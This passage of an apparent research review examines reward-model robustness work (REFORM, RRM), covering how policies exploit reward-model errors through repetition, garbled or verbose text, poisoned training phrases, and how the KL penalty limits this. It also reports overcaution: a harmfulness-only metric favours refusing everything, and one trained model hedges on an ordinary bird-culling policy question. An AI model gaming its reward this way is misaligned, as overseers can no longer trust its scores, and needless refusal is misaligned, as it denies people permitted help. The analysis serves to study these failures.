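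Bukharin and colleagues also retrained a reward model on its failures. They added responses from their trained adversary to its training data, which made the reward model harder to exploit and gave better results when they used it to train a policy.

### Effects on policies

A reward model's accuracy matters less than the behaviour of the policies it selects or trains. Pathmanathan and Huang compared their original and retrained reward models in three uses:

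- In best-of-16 sampling on BeaverTails, the responses chosen by REFORM were slightly less harmful and about as readable.
- With PPO, the REFORM policy was also slightly less harmful. Its wording was a little more varied and its meaning a little less so, across 16 responses to each prompt.
- For DPO, a base policy wrote two responses to each training prompt, and the reward model decided which was preferred. The policy trained on REFORM's choices was slightly less harmful, with slightly less variety in both wording and meaning.

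The results appear only as charts, and they are encouraging mainly because nothing got visibly worse. "Utility" in these experiments means Gemini's harmfulness rating, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible result. One printed answer shows why that is a concern. A user whose state has too many pigeons asks how to write a policy for culling a species of bird, and the PPO-trained model replies that it doesn't know whether it is allowed to answer directly.

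The DPO experiment is a weak test of overshooting because the reward model only ranks two responses, so scoring a repetitive response 5 points too high has the same effect as scoring it just high enough to win. PPO responds to the size of the reward, but the researchers stopped training early, before the policy had much chance to exploit errors.

The best evidence that retraining helped comes from the responses that the original model scored far too low. The reward rose from −11.81 to 5.72 for the refusal to help manipulate public records, from −19.63 to 6.09 for the description of crack cocaine, and from −11.19 to 9.00 for the advice to the environmental regulator. The reward for a set of tips for robbing a gas station also rose, from −13.44 to −4.75. Rewards for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but the retrained model scores the robbery tips more than 10 points below the other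 three responses, while the original scored them above the description of crack cocaine. All four responses are in ordinary English, so for these prompts the new pairs helped with much more than spelling.

### When the base policy offers no protection

Pathmanathan and Huang anticipate the concern that policies will write odd text if the reward model tolerates it. They answer that every policy is constrained by a base policy. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among the base policy's responses, and PPO and DPO penalise moving away from the base policy. If the base policy doesn't write repetitive or misspelt text, they argue, the reward model has no such text to reward.

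This answer works for text that the base policy practically never writes, such as "CybeaR AttaCK", but fails for text it writes occasionally. If 2% of its responses are repetitive and the reward model always scores those highest, at least one of 16 samples will be repetitive for 28% of prompts, and best-of-16 will select a repetitive one every time.

Liu and colleagues show how much selection alone can change a policy's style. When they picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt, their standard reward model chose responses averaging 2,992 characters, while RRM chose ones averaging 1,770. In another experiment, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The standard reward model then selected responses with that phrase more often than RRM did.

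REFORM's printed example of best-of-16 sampling is worrying. The selected response begins by objecting to the request, then drifts into text such as "connected chatAE;)" and "imcompetent". The base policy evidently writes garbled text sometimes. The paper doesn't print the other 15 responses or the original reward model's choice, so it is unclear whether retraining made this selection more likely.

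In PPO and DPO, the protection depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Ideally, this kind of training multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), as in the formula for a steered policy from *GenARM*. Suppose the base policy writes text like the repetitive response, which has a 5.36-point advantage, once in 1,000 responses and clean text otherwise.

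| β | Share of repetitive responses after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

Early stopping keeps a policy from reaching this ideal, but a developer who trains longer or lowers β to increase the reward loses much of the protection. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found in their poisoning experiments that a lower β made the policy easier to corrupt.

Verbosity is the most likely problem in practice, because every base policy can write long answers. In Liu and colleagues' training data, about 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones, so a standard reward model could learn to favour length even without REFORM's pairs.

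The answer doesn't apply when the reward model ranks text from other sources, because no base policy limits what people submit. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest this use for the retrained model. Someone who wanted a higher rank from it could try repeating each point several times, which the original model would probably have penalized.
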